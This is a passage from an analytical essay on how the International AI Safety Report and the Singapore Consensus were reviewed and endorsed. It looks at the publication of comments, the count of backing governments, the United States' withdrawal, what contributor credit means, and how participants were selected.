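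Governments negotiate only the summary of an IPCC report line by line and accept the long scientific chapters behind it as a whole. The main text of the International AI Safety Report is therefore closer to an IPCC chapter than its executive summary is to an IPCC summary.

Publishing the comments would do more to show whether the claim was contested. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments, and anyone can look up what a government or a scientist said about a passage and how the authors replied. With a similar archive for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a reader could check whether an AI company had asked for a softer statement about alignment and, if so, judge its reason.

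If comments are published, people may be less frank because their employers or governments can read them. An engineer might tell the writers privately that her company's tests are worse than they look, but she would be much less likely to say so in a public file. Publishing the comments without names would partly address this. The 2024 rules require the process to be open and publicly known, with an exception for confidential government information, but they don't require individual comments to be published.

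### What government backing amounts to

The 2025 Consensus describes the International AI Safety Report as backed by 33 governments. The 2026 Consensus puts the number at 29. It looks as if four governments withdrew, but most of the difference comes from a change in how the writers counted:

| Nominating bodies | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 29 |
| European Union, United Nations and OECD | 3 | 3 |
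| Total | 33 | 32 |

The 33 "governments" of the 2025 Consensus therefore included three international bodies. The 2026 Consensus left these out and counted 29 national governments. The United States was the only country no longer on the list. The 2026 Report refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if the total includes the organisations.

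"Backed" is also a stronger word than the facts support. Bengio and colleagues write on the Report's publication page that each of the 29 nations nominated a representative to the panel. In its announcement, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report more carefully attributed the backing to the panel, not to governments. Bengio noted in the November 2025 update that the panel gave only technical feedback. So a country's place on the list shows that its government took part and had a chance to comment, but not that its officials read the chapter on loss of control or accept what it says about alignment.

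Some nominees weren't officials. In January 2025, Japan's nominee was Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group, and China's was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others were senior civil servants, such as Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. An academic nominee can criticise a sentence about alignment on technical grounds without asking a minister first. This probably improves the review but makes it harder to treat the result as a government's position.

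Taking part involved some commitment to the result. According to the official list of Bengio's panel, its members would "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". A government that thought the findings were baseless would have had a reason not to send anyone.

Ministers spoke in their own names only in the forewords. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that global frameworks for managing AI risk "are still immature" and that the evidence has significant gaps. His comments are compatible with the finding on alignment, but they concern risk management in general. In 2025, the French and British ministers wrote that experts continued to disagree about where frontier AI was heading and how large its effects would be.

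### The missing country

The United States took part for most of the time the 2026 Report was being planned and written. Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce represented it on the panel for the January 2025 Report. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, had replaced him. The Second Key Update still counted 30 countries in November, but the 2026 Report lists 29, without the United States.

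When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support it, though he said American officials had commented on earlier versions of it. The Department of Commerce didn't answer a request to explain the decision.

This is the best-documented disagreement around the 2026 edition, and nobody has publicly connected it to alignment. The officials may have disliked something in the text, but its 220 pages cover jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and open models as well as loss of control, so any objection might have had nothing to do with alignment.

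The United States may also have had no particular objection. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so its absence fits a wider retreat from international bodies. Its support for the 2025 Report, which contains the firmest sentence about unreliable methods, is weak evidence of its position. The experts had finished writing that report before a new administration took office, and it came out nine days later.

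The report could be published without American agreement. At the IPCC, American delegates could have held up approval of the summary until the other countries met their objections or found a compromise. The report's statements about alignment therefore went out without the support of the country where many of the leading AI companies are based.

### What a contributor's name certifies

Under the 2024 rules, the names of the writers and senior advisers would be published and they would "assume shared credit as contributors", but sharing credit for a report doesn't mean agreeing with it. The disclaimer in the 2025 edition states that the text "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". Taken literally, the 2025 wording denied that the report represented even the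 views of Bengio, its Chair, which was almost certainly not intended.

A disclaimer like this is hard to avoid with so many contributors. As an illustration, suppose 100 people contribute to a report and each of them agrees with 95% of its sentences. If their disagreements were unrelated, the chance that all 100 agreed with a given sentence would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

In practice, disagreements cluster on controversial sentences, so contributors would agree unanimously on far more of the text than this suggests. But the controversial sentences probably include some about loss of control.

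The contributors also did very different amounts of work. The writing group of the 2026 Report includes specialists in labour markets, biology and cyber security, and someone who helped with the employment section may have had no part in the discussion of alignment. Reviewers had even less responsibility for the result. The acknowledgements show only that an organisation commented, so a company that asked for twenty changes and got none would be listed the same way as one that asked for none.

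*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists conference participants, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They contributed as individuals, and their views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". The list is therefore evidence that some OpenAI researchers helped produce a text that describes a particular alignment method as unreliable, but not that OpenAI itself holds that view.

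Many readers will take the list of names as a sign of support despite the disclaimer, so a researcher who believed that alignment was already solved would have had a good reason to ask the organisers to leave her off it.

### Who chose the contributors?

A critic could object that the agreement partly reflects who was invited. If organisers who worry about AI invite people who share that worry, the participants can be expected to agree that the problem is serious.

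The effect can be strong. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 500 think alignment should be a top priority and 500 don't. If the organisers invite 75 from the first group and 25 from the second, three-quarters of the people in the room will think alignment should be a top priority, compared with half of the field.

But selection distorts a finding only if it favours people with a particular opinion on that finding. If 90% of the researchers on each side accept that present methods are unreliable, about 90% of the participants will too, however many come from each side. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that loss of control is likely, yet also think developers can't rely on the model itself as the main defence. So the objection applies more to claims about how urgent alignment research is than to the claim that existing methods are unreliable.

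The rules for the International AI Safety Report partly answer the objection. The Chair chooses the writers and senior advisers, but the rules call for experts with a wide range of views and for openness about contributors' interests. Governments nominate the panel members. The Chair also included Narayanan and Kapoor, despite their public scepticism. The AI companies that reviewed the text had the knowledge and commercial motive to point out a reliable alignment method if they had one.

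The contributor lists still have gaps. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and none of the four documents lists him as a contributor. He may have declined an invitation, which the lists wouldn't show.

The selection of participants is harder to judge for the Consensus, because its accounts of the process describe how participants commented on the drafts but not how the organisers decided whom to invite. The participants had varied interests. In 2025 they included staff of companies that sell AI and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. But people who attend a conference on AI safety are more likely than other AI researchers to think the subject is worth their time.
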